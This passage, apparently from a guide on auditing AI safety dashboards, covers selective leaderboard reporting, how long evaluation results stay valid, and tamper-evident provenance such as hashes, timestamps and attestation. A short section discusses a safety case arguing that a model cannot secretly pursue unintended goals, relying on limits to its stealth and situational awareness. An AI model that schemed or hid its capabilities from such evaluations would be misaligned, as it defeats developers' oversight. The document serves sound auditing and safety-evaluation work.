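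*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for models that providers were testing under anonymous names. They counted 27 from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Providers could test several variants and did not have to publish all the scores.

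Their central argument is the same as in the example of the ten runs. If a provider tests N variants and obtains the ratings β̂₁ to β̂_N, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

for every variant k, provided that N is at least 2, that the variants come from the same distribution and that the ratings vary. The expected value of the best rating is higher than that of any one rating chosen in advance.

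To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers disclosed that several of them work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

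Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a provider that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena's stronger argument is that the gain is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing added 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The simulation is weak evidence of the gain's size, and the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20.

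Arena also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test several variants. The evidence establishes the direction of the bias, but its size is disputed. The bias could last longer on a safety dashboard than on Arena, because a fixed test result receives no new votes and a lucky score stays on the page until someone repeats the test.

The leaderboard result that Meta advertised for Llama 4 Maverick was selected, and it came from a different version than the one Meta released. Meta's launch announcement in April 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduces, gave a rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. In a statement Willison quotes, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according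 to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". The team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Each score could then be real even though no single model had achieved them all. A safety dashboard would have the same fault if it took its harmful-answer rate from a version with strict filters and its rate of needless refusals from a version without them.

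Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing, and keeps it marked until enough new votes arrive after release. A provider that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it completes the test and releases the score. Arena has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025.

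Providers may still test multiple private variants, limited only by Arena's capacity, and may withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. The policy includes neither, so a reader can't tell from a rating how many variants the provider tried.

### Signs and tests

Values that never change are suspicious. If a system with a true rate of 5% is tested on 200 new prompts every week, two weeks in a row will produce the same count about 9% of the time, but five weeks in a row will do so only about once in 8,000 times. The count can also stay steady for legitimate reasons, such as ordinary caching or a fixed set of prompts run at a low randomness setting, so the next step is to look at the raw answers.

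An auditor can catch some invented figures with arithmetic. A rate based on 200 answers must be a multiple of 0.5%, so if a tile shows 1.7% of 200 answers, either the rate is wrong or someone has changed the number of answers without saying so. The auditor can then recount the harmful answers in the logs and compare the total with the tile.

The most direct test for substitution is to disconnect the data source, preferably on a private copy of the dashboard. The tile should change to "no data" once any cached data expires. If it keeps showing a number, the auditor should find where in the code that number comes from. The auditor can also feed the copy a clearly bad result, such as 50 harmful answers in 200, and check that the tile turns red. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way, when a deliberate violation failed to set off the check meant to catch it.

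Outsiders can do a weaker version of this in a browser. They can use its developer tools to list the page's requests and block them one at a time. They can also search the page's code for the displayed number and for words such as "sample", "mock" and "fallback". Finding the number in the code of a static page proves nothing by itself, because real results are stored there too. The publisher should be able to produce the results file that the number came from.

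Requests for evidence should include the data behind a summary table. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) found that AI tools could easily imitate a few sets of laboratory measurements, including the noise, but had trouble producing long, consistent sequences. The researchers therefore recommend sharing large volumes of primary data. For a safety test, that means all 200 prompts and answers with their timestamps, although someone could still fake a complete set with more effort.

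To find selected results, the auditor has to count the runs that were started as well as those the publisher reported. The auditor can find traces of unreported runs in job scheduler records, run numbers and the model provider's bills. If a page shows runs 3, 8 and 14, the other eleven need an explanation. Some will have crashed or used the wrong settings, and it is reasonable to exclude those if the decision didn't depend on their scores. Registering runs in advance makes the count much easier.

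### Withholding hazardous test items

Some gaps in the published evidence are deliberate and justified. A test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon may contain questions, and especially answers, that would be dangerous to publish. Harmless items may also need to stay private so that developers can't train their models on them.

When test items are secret, readers have to trust whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks, including bias in the choice of data, when evaluators hide some or all of their testing process. A publisher can reduce the need for trust by letting an independent evaluator with suitable security inspect the items, and by publishing harmless examples in the same format. The examples also need a label, because an easy, hand-picked question gives a poor idea of how hard the test is.

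A dashboard can keep dangerous test items confidential and still publish the number of questions, the subjects they cover, the grading method and the number of runs. A label such as "Lowest of ten runs, 200 confidential prompts each; average of all ten, 5%" would not help an attacker.

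## Decide how long a result remains valid

On 12 April, the evidence behind the hypothetical tile is 41 days old. Before publishing the tile, the developer should have set a rule for when its evidence becomes too old. The result could expire after a fixed period, when something relevant changes, or at whichever comes first.

The developer updated the model on 20 March, so the rules give different expiry dates. This table ignores the later change to the grader:

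| Rule | Expiry if the dashboard team hears of the update | Expiry if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day limit | 1 April | 1 April |
| 90-day limit | 31 May | 31 May |
| Expiry on change | 20 March | Never |
| Expiry on change, plus a 30-day limit | 20 March | 1 April |

A 30-day limit leaves the tile green for 12 days after the update, and a 90-day limit leaves it green for 72 days. Expiry on change gives the right date, but gives none if the team doesn't hear about the update.

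### Calendar limits

Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* that every published score should carry a validity window whose length depends on the type of evidence. Labels from crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study with human evaluators for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. When the window ends, the score's reliability drops to a floor that means "uncertain, not disproved". On a dashboard, an expired green tile would therefore turn grey rather than red.

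The main advantage of a calendar limit is that it works without any information about the system. It requires a retest even if nobody has noticed a change.

These windows rest partly on evidence that test questions leak into training data. According to research cited by Gilda and Gilda, a fixed test set is useful for six to twelve months. But a leak makes the test unreliable only for models trained after it, and doesn't affect earlier models' existing scores. Leaks are therefore a stronger reason to replace old questions than to discard old results.

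Gilda and Gilda also concede that teams might rerun a test just to get a new date. They answer that a rerun renews the evidence only at the same grade. On their scale from 0 to 1, a score from a model grader can never count for more than 0.70, however often the team repeats the test. This limit stops weak evidence from passing as strong, but it doesn't help a reader whose "new" result came from stored answers. Their "weeks" and "months" are only suggestions, because they leave the actual rate of decay to future research.

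### Why age is not a measure of error

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. When a study appeared, the newest model in it had been out for a median of 281 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, a successor to at least one tested model family was already available, and only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

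A recently published paper can still report results from old models. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were about 455 to 722 days old. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them without a second reviewer, so the figures describe only these 40 studies.

Iacono argues against concluding that most of the 40 results are wrong: "Age is not an effect size". A successor may score about the same as the old model, and the old result may still be the best evidence about the system that people used at the time. An older result may apply to fewer of the systems in use, but it remains evidence about the system that the researchers tested.

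The green status on the invented tile can expire because it is a claim about the system in use now, whereas the statement "3 of 200 answers were harmful on 2 March, in the version before the 20 March update" never expires. Validity periods therefore apply to claims, and one test can support several claims with different periods.

Iacono proposes a rough order of how quickly results go out of date. Rankings and statements about what AI can do may change with the next major model. Refusals and tool use depend on the whole product, so results about them need rechecking when the product or its policies change. Patterns of error can persist after the scores that revealed them are out of date, and findings about how people trust or adopt AI often age more slowly. Nobody has tested this order as an expiry schedule, but it suggests that a harmful-answer rate, which depends heavily on what the system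 refuses, needs rechecking after such changes more than most results do.

Iacono's objection rules out discounting a result by some percentage for each month of age, but it allows a calendar limit that protects against changes nobody noticed. To set that limit, a publisher has to estimate how often such changes happen.

### A rate of decay

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that organisations base the interval between reviews on a measured rate of decay and not on calendar convention. They illustrate the idea with a formula for the confidence that evidence gives to a decision, such as keeping a system in service:

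confidence at time t = C₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

C₀ is the confidence at time t₀, when the evidence is new, and λ is the decay rate. The decision needs a minimum confidence, τ. Setting the formula equal to τ and solving for the elapsed time gives a validity period:

t − t₀ = ln(C₀/τ) / λ

Suppose C₀ is 0.95 and τ is 0.80. The evidence lasts 125 days if λ is 0.5 per year, and 31 days if λ is 2 per year. Srivastava and Sah don't estimate λ for any system. They describe the exponential curve as illustrative and accept that real decay is often sudden.

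The invented tile shows the problem with a smooth curve. Between 19 and 21 March, the curve would barely fall, although the developer replaced the model in those two days. The same curve does give an exact answer to a narrower question, which is how likely it is that nobody has changed the system since the test. If changes arrive at random at a constant average rate λ, the chance of no change during time t is

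P(no change) = e^(−λt)

Researchers can estimate this λ by counting changes.

### Thirty days and 180 days

Chauvin and colleagues supply a count from their hourly tracking of first-token probabilities at 189 endpoints. An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each. Adding up their figures for ten providers gives 42.8 endpoint-years and 37 suspected changes, so

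λ = 37 / 42.8 ≈ 0.86 changes per endpoint per year

The chance of no detected change is then 93% after 30 days (e^(−0.86 × 30/365)) and 65% after 180 days. If a dashboard tested 100 such endpoints on the same day, about 35 would have at least one detected change by day 180.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | No detected change in 30 days | No detected change in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
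| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 83% | 34% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 86% | 40% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 93% | 66% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 93% | 66% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 97% | 84% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | – | – |
| Azure, Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 4.6 | 3 | 95% | 72% |
| All | 42.8 | 37 | 93% | 65% |

For OpenAI, the formula would give a 100% chance of no change at any age, which is not credible. No changes were seen in 6.9 endpoint-years, but if changes are independent, the rate could still be up to about 3/6.9, or 0.43 per year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of no change in 180 days would be 81%.

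A publisher can also set the limit based on the risk it accepts. To keep the chance of no detected change at q or higher, it can set the limit at −ln(q)/λ. At the overall rate, the limit is 44 days for a 90% chance and 22 days for a 95% chance.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, but one Nebius endpoint had three changes between August and October 2025. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the study probably counted the same events twice. The rate for Fireworks is also about six times the rate for xAI, so the overall average may not describe either provider well.

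Undetected changes make the figures too optimistic. The method flagged only large shifts and could miss a new content filter. If it caught half of all changes, the true rate would be twice as high and the 180-day figure would fall from 65% to 43%. But some detected changes are harmless. One at Chutes was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of changes that matter for safety.

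The later study by Chauvin and colleagues, which used only the text of the answers, suggests a higher rate. It found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. This is eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has an 82% chance of no detected change in 30 days and a 31% chance in 180 days. With only eight changes, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.7 per year, so the true rates in the two studies may not differ. The estimate is even less certain because two of the eight changes affected the same DeepSeek model at different hosts and may have had a common cause.

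For models on outside hosts, the data support a limit of weeks rather than a year, but they don't show whether 30 days is better than 45. Averages are also a poor guide to a single case. Applying the overall rate to the invented tile gives a 91% chance that nothing had changed in 41 days, even though the developer had updated the model.

### Expiry when something changes

Aviation has had to decide when a change ends an approval. The standard DO-330 covers software tools that manufacturers use when they certify aircraft software. Such a tool needs a formal qualification, and Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes what happens when a manufacturer wants to use it again:

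- If the tool, its environment and its operating requirements are identical to those in the original qualification, the qualification stands.
- If only the environment has changed, the qualification stands if the manufacturer shows that the new environment is equivalent and the operating requirements still apply.
- If the tool has changed, the manufacturer has to requalify it. An impact analysis determines which parts of the old qualification still hold.

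The aviation rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and the qualification lapses by default. A dashboard that keeps a tile green until someone proves it wrong does the opposite. Under the aviation rule, a developer that rewrote its system prompt would have to either withdraw the green status or show that the new prompt didn't affect the rate of harmful answers.

Under DO-330, a change matters if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives, regardless of its size. By the same reasoning, adding one sentence to a system prompt could invalidate a safety result, but moving to new servers might not.

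Zietsman applies the comparison with aviation to documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts and policies, not to test scores. He also points out that aviation's methods don't work for AI systems themselves, because these can respond differently to the same input. A developer therefore can't show that two versions are equivalent by comparing one answer per question. It needs a statistical test that bounds how much the behaviour may have changed, such as the one Kaplan developed.

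Zietsman proposes combining both kinds of expiry. A document would list the events that end its validity, set a time limit that applies even if none of them occurs, and name the person responsible for rechecking it. The time limit is necessary because the author may not foresee every relevant event, and a listed event may go unnoticed.

### The Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, turns the combined rule into a record format. R-BED is a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, published in November 2026, and its Evidence Validity Register holds an entry for each piece of evidence behind such a decision. An entry for the invented tile could look like this:

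| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5% of answers to the test prompts are harmful |
| Supporting test | Run of 2 March, with a link to all 200 answers |
| Configuration | Exact model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, data sources, filters and monitoring settings |
| Operating conditions | Single requests in English |
| Date of evidence | 2 March |
| Owner | A named member of staff |
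| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Review date and final expiry | 1 April and 1 May |
| Invalidation triggers | A major model update, or the removal of a filter |
| Required reassessment | Collect and grade 200 new answers |
| Decision that relies on it | The green status |
| Declared dependencies | Model and filters: critical. System prompt: relevant. Search tool: peripheral |

The final expiry is optional, but evidence for a claim about severe or irreversible harm must have invalidation triggers. Uncertainty also matters when the evidence is new. Srivastava accepts a claim about a rate only if the top of the confidence interval is within a limit fixed before the test. The tile's result therefore supports a limit of 5% but not one of 2%, even though the measured rate is 1.5%.

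When a component changes, the register looks up the effect in a table. The rows show the size of the change, and the columns show how strongly the evidence depends on the component:

| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

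"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, and can support an existing decision only until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim. The claim's status then returns to "unresolved", which Srivastava stresses doesn't mean safe.

Suppose the 20 March update was major. The evidence depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid that day, 23 days before the reader looks at the tile. The tile should then turn grey and read "status unknown since 20 March". The page rebuild on 10 April can't restore the green status.

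If the developer had called the update minor, the table would require a retest, and with a 14-day deadline the tile could stay green until 3 April. If the developer had called it a patch, a member of staff could have reviewed the evidence and left the tile green until it reached a calendar limit. The label therefore greatly affects how long the tile stays green, and the people who choose it may prefer a green tile. DO-330's test is better in this respect because it depends on the effect of a change. A developer could combine the two approaches by running a short set of safety questions on the new version and basing the label on the results.

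Srivastava's list of components includes the model, prompts, tools, data, controls and monitoring, but not the grader. A dashboard publisher should add the grader, because otherwise the register would not reflect the 1 April revision, even if the model had stayed the same.

If a register entry declares no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, because nobody can show that the change left the evidence unaffected. This rule removes the incentive to leave the field blank, but it doesn't catch an incomplete list. If the tile's entry listed the model but omitted the filters, removing a filter would not trigger a retest. An auditor has to compare the list with the real system to find the omission.

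Many small changes can also add up, but a patch never requires more than a review, however many patches came before it. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't account for this accumulation and recommends that organisations set a limit on cumulative changes.

Under R-BED, permission to operate a system can't outlast the final expiry of any evidence it depends on. By the same logic, a dashboard score that combines several results should expire when the first of them does. R-BED also limits the permission itself to 90 days for the riskiest uses, 180 days for the next tier and 365 days for the rest, but these are illustrative defaults.

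With the register, a company doesn't have to repeat every test after a change. In Srivastava's invented example of a customer-service agent that issues refunds, a major model update invalidates one of four pieces of evidence, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and leaves the fourth unaffected. The example illustrates the rules but isn't evidence that they work well, because Srivastava chose the dependencies to reproduce results from an earlier document. Nobody has tested the register in practice, so it is not known whether teams could keep such records at a reasonable cost or whether the records would lead to better decisions.

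### Update rules in the EU and California

The EU has a combined rule, though it applies to reports, not dashboards. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to write a Model Report for each general-purpose model that could pose large-scale ("systemic") risks. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

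A signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions has occurred;
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people are using the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems;
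- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new findings have cast doubt on the original tests, or much better tests have become available.

The last example goes beyond the Evidence Validity Register's table, because a result can lose value even when no part of the system has changed. If researchers discover a new way to get harmful answers out of a model, an earlier test that didn't try it is weaker evidence of the model's safety than it seemed.

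If the company causes the trigger by deliberately changing a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For other triggers, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". If the hypothetical developer had signed the Code and its 20 March update had undermined the case for its model, the new report would have been due before 20 March.

A signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will be out in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under the Code's criteria. The exception for unchanged models makes the six-month limit less useful for catching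 unnoticed changes, because a company that hasn't noticed a change will believe it qualifies.

Each updated report needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office access within five business days of a confirmed update. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report. These rules don't require the company to update a public results page, so the AI Office could have a current report while the public page still shows an old result.

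These provisions come from the Code's July 2025 text. The Code was still in use in late 2026, when DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave companies guidance on another of its commitments. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the law behind the Code, on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act changed in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026).

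California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on developers' own schedules. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the state.

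The law therefore sets calendar limits for frameworks and summaries and a change trigger for public reports, but no maximum age for a published test result. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify what they report. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and the California law, and has a section on updating model reports.

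Some developers set reporting intervals voluntarily. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. This limits the time between reports but not the age of the test results in them. A September report can repeat a January result, so each result still needs its own test date and validity period.

### The duration of a safety case

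A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found and recommends that anyone reviewing a safety case find out how long it is valid and what justifies that period.

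Their reason is specific to arguments that a model is incapable of something. Such an argument depends on limits to the model's stealth and situational awareness (its understanding of its own circumstances). Some of the abilities behind these are also useful in a product, so the developer is working to improve them. Normal progress can therefore undermine the argument without any accident or unexpected change.

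According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to leave a safety margin below the dangerous level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing won't reach the dangerous level either.

A margin like this can justify a calendar limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous level is 60 points on some test, the alert threshold is 45, and models improve by at most 5 points a month. A model just below the threshold would need at least (60 − 45)/5 = 3 months to reach the dangerous level, so three months is the longest its result could defensibly remain valid. Outsiders could check each of these numbers. The assumed rate of improvement is the weakest of them, because a new training method could produce a sudden jump.

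The reviewers also want the safety case to list the observed behaviours that would invalidate it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, an obvious trigger would be a later version passing the tests of both stealth and situational awareness, even just a week after the company published the case.

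## Keep a record of origin that outsiders can verify

The reader of the invented tile sees a number, a colour and a date, but not the model version, the grader or the day of the test, which the developer may know. A published provenance record would supply these facts. The developer could still edit them later, so the record also needs protection that outsiders can check.

### The minimum record

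A record should let someone else repeat the test, or at least work out why a repeat gives a different result. The tile's record could look like this, with invented names and version numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 4, registered on 1 March |
| Configuration | Model assistant-0211, system prompt 14, search tool on, output filter 6, serving software 3.2 |
| Test set | harmful-requests 2.0, 200 prompts, with a hash of the file |
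| Grader | harm-grader 1.4, rubric 3 |
| Settings | Temperature (randomness) 1.0, at most 800 tokens per answer, answer cache off |
| Start and end | 2 March, 09:00 to 09:52 UTC |
| Counts | 206 requests, 6 timeouts (all resent), 200 answers, 200 graded, none excluded, 3 harmful |
| Who ran it | The developer's own test team, with a named contact |
| Logs | Link to all requests and replies, with a hash of the file |
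| Validity | Review on 1 April and expiry on 1 May, or earlier after a major model update or the removal of a filter |
| Corrections | 20 March: model updated, so the result no longer covers the system in use. 1 April: grader revised, answers rescored in a new record |

Omitting even one of these fields can make a score impossible to interpret. The model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, because the two runs used different test software. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, also found that a test set's name isn't enough to identify its questions. They reran a published benchmark from the same recipe and got different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A hash of the prompts would have revealed the mismatch.

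The logs matter because they can reveal failed tests that scores alone cannot. On another benchmark, Batzner and colleagues found that the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while their own rerun produced real answers with low scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that logs should be expected with every model release, because the public now has to trust benchmark results "without evidence".

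Corrections should leave the original record in place, so that anyone who cited the old figure can still find it. Batzner and colleagues propose that the corrected and original records link to each other. A faulty record would stay in the database, labeled "retracted" and with a reason given. The group had not yet had to use these rules in a dispute.

### Two formats and what published results leave out

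Every Eval Ever is a shared format for test results and a public database that held more than 200,000 of them in May 2026. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a site that combines these results with descriptions of the benchmarks. They also wrote a long checklist for evaluators, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice. The two projects ask for different things:

| Information | Every Eval Ever format | Evaluation Cards checklist |
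|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model name required, host and settings optional | Everything used in the run, including tools and random seeds |
| Test date | Optional | A timeline from the runs to publication |
| Failures | Optional, in a file of individual answers | Full logs with failures and retries |
| Unreported runs | No dedicated field | Earlier model versions tested but not reported |
| Validity | No field | Events that should prompt a new evaluation, but no set period |
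| Corrections | Links between old and new records (proposed) | A way to publish corrections |

The checklist is closer to the minimum record, but the Evaluation Cards site collects only part of it. Reuel and colleagues left out most decisions made before and during a run, because published reports rarely mention them and evaluators tend not to fill in long forms.

Every Eval Ever doesn't require the date of the test, which is its most serious gap for anyone worried about stale results. It requires only the date when someone created the record, so a result from 2024 can have a complete record that shows only today's date. The software that converts results into the format can also replace missing values with misleading ones. The converter for HELM, a test framework from Stanford, uses the time of conversion as the test date if it finds no request times. The converter for another framework,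 lm-eval-harness, marks an answer as wrong and scores it zero if it finds no numerical score. A dashboard publisher that adopts the format should make the test date compulsory and leave unknown values blank.

Published results omit much of the information needed to repeat a test. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Batzner and colleagues found that more than 98% of the results in their database did not identify the service that ran the model.

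These figures probably exaggerate how often evaluators fail to write down their settings. About 71% of the results in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and a setting in a paper's appendix can easily be lost when the result is added to a database. The two studies also share data, so they don't confirm each other independently. But whatever the cause, the settings are still missing for a reader who starts from the public record, and that reader can seldom check one result against another. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

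### Tracing the tile back to the answers

A table of facts doesn't show how the developer got from 200 answers to a green tile. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes such a lineage in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as files and model versions. Activities use entities and produce new ones, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. The tile's lineage would look like this:

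| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run, 2 March | 200 prompts, model configuration | 200 answers | Test team |
| Grading, 2 March | 200 answers, grader 1.4 | 200 verdicts | Test team |
| Counting, 2 March | 200 verdicts | Rate of 1.5% | Counting script |
| Page build, 10 April | Rate of 1.5%, page template | The tile | Build software |

A program can follow the links from the tile to the answers and find the date, 2 March. It can also find every tile that depends on grader 1.4, which would be useful when the developer revises the grader on 1 April.

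People forget to create these links. OpenLineage, an open standard for data-processing software, lets programs report them as they run. Each run of a job has a unique number. The software sends a START event when the run begins and a COMPLETE, FAIL or ABORT event when it ends. The events can list the data that went in and came out, with details such as version numbers. These lists would reveal a nightly job that keeps finishing without new results, because its input version would never change. A START event without an end event points to a run that crashed, is still going or has had its end event deleted.

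Lineage shows where a number came from but not what it means. *EIO-Agents* (2026) makes this point about provenance formats in general, and proposes that evaluators also record which claim the evidence supports and what decision may follow from it. Even a complete lineage for the tile wouldn't show whether 1.5% is low enough to justify green, so the record should also link to the threshold.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

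Suppose the run of 2 March found 9 harmful answers, and on 10 April someone at the developer edits the results file to show 3. The lineage wouldn't reveal the change, because the same person could edit the lineage too.

A hash could reveal the edit, just as Replicate's hashes reveal a changed deployment. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a file of any size a code, usually written as 64 characters. If a journalist saved the original file's code on 2 March, the edited file won't match it. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the code, but not who wrote the file or whether its contents are true. The check only works if an outsider has a copy of the code, because a developer that keeps the only copy can replace it along with the file.

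A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The developer could also sign the edited file, but a reader who had kept the signed original would then have two contradictory files signed by the developer. The developer could disown one only by claiming that someone had stolen its key.

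The edited file could still have a false date. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, describes a trusted outside service that provides "proof-of-existence" for data at a particular time. The developer sends the service a hash of the file, and the service adds the time and signs both without needing to see the file. If the original got its timestamp on 2 March, the edited version can't get one earlier than 10 April without the service's help.

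A timestamp proves that data existed by a certain time, but the data may be much older. The developer could get a valid timestamp today for answers from last year. Timestamps therefore prevent backdating, but they don't stop a developer from presenting old answers as new.

### Finding one record among 1,024

The developer could also delete the original record and hope that nobody kept a copy. An append-only log makes the deletion hard to hide. It is a public list that anyone with permission can add records to, and outsiders can check that no records are missing.

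Suppose the log holds 1,024 records. The log's software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. The root depends on every record in the log.

To prove that the tile's record is in the log, the operator doesn't have to send the other 1,023 records. The reader hashes the tile's record and needs only the hash of its neighbour to calculate the hash of the pair. The hash of the neighbouring pair then gives the hash of all four, and so on. Each step doubles the number of records covered, so the reader needs

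log₂(1,024) = 10

hashes from the operator. After ten steps, the reader's result should equal the published root. With SHA-256, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes. Doubling the log to 2,048 records adds just one hash to the proof.

This proves that the record is in the log now. To show that nobody has removed anything since 2 March, the operator has to prove that today's log begins with exactly the records that produced the 2 March root. It can do this with another short list of hashes, but only if someone outside kept the old root. Otherwise the operator could rebuild the log without an unwelcome record. An operator could also show different logs to different people, so readers need to compare the roots they receive. Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of proofs.

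### A random challenge

An auditor can rule out a recorded reply by sending the system an unpredictable random number, which the system must include in its signed reply. A reply recorded earlier can't contain that number. RFC 9334, a 2023 document that sets out a common design for checking remote systems, lists this as one way to show that a reply is fresh.

The number proves that the signature is new, but a server could put today's number beside old answers from March and sign them together. The auditor can prevent this by making the answers depend on the number, for example by using it to choose 200 prompts from a large private pool. If the auditor sends the number at 09:00 and the finished results have a timestamp of 10:00, the model must have answered within that hour, unless someone had already collected answers to the whole pool.

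### Attestation from secure hardware

None of these tools shows which model produced the answers, and behavioural fingerprints can't prove it if the provider is determined to hide a change of model.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers stronger evidence. The chip isolates and encrypts this part of the computer, so even the machine's operator normally can't read or change what happens inside. The chip also hashes the software loaded into the TEE and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. An auditor can then confirm that the expected software is running by checking the signature against the chip maker's certificates and comparing the hash with the expected value.

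Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype that applies this to safety tests:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image, and its hardware signs a statement of what is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
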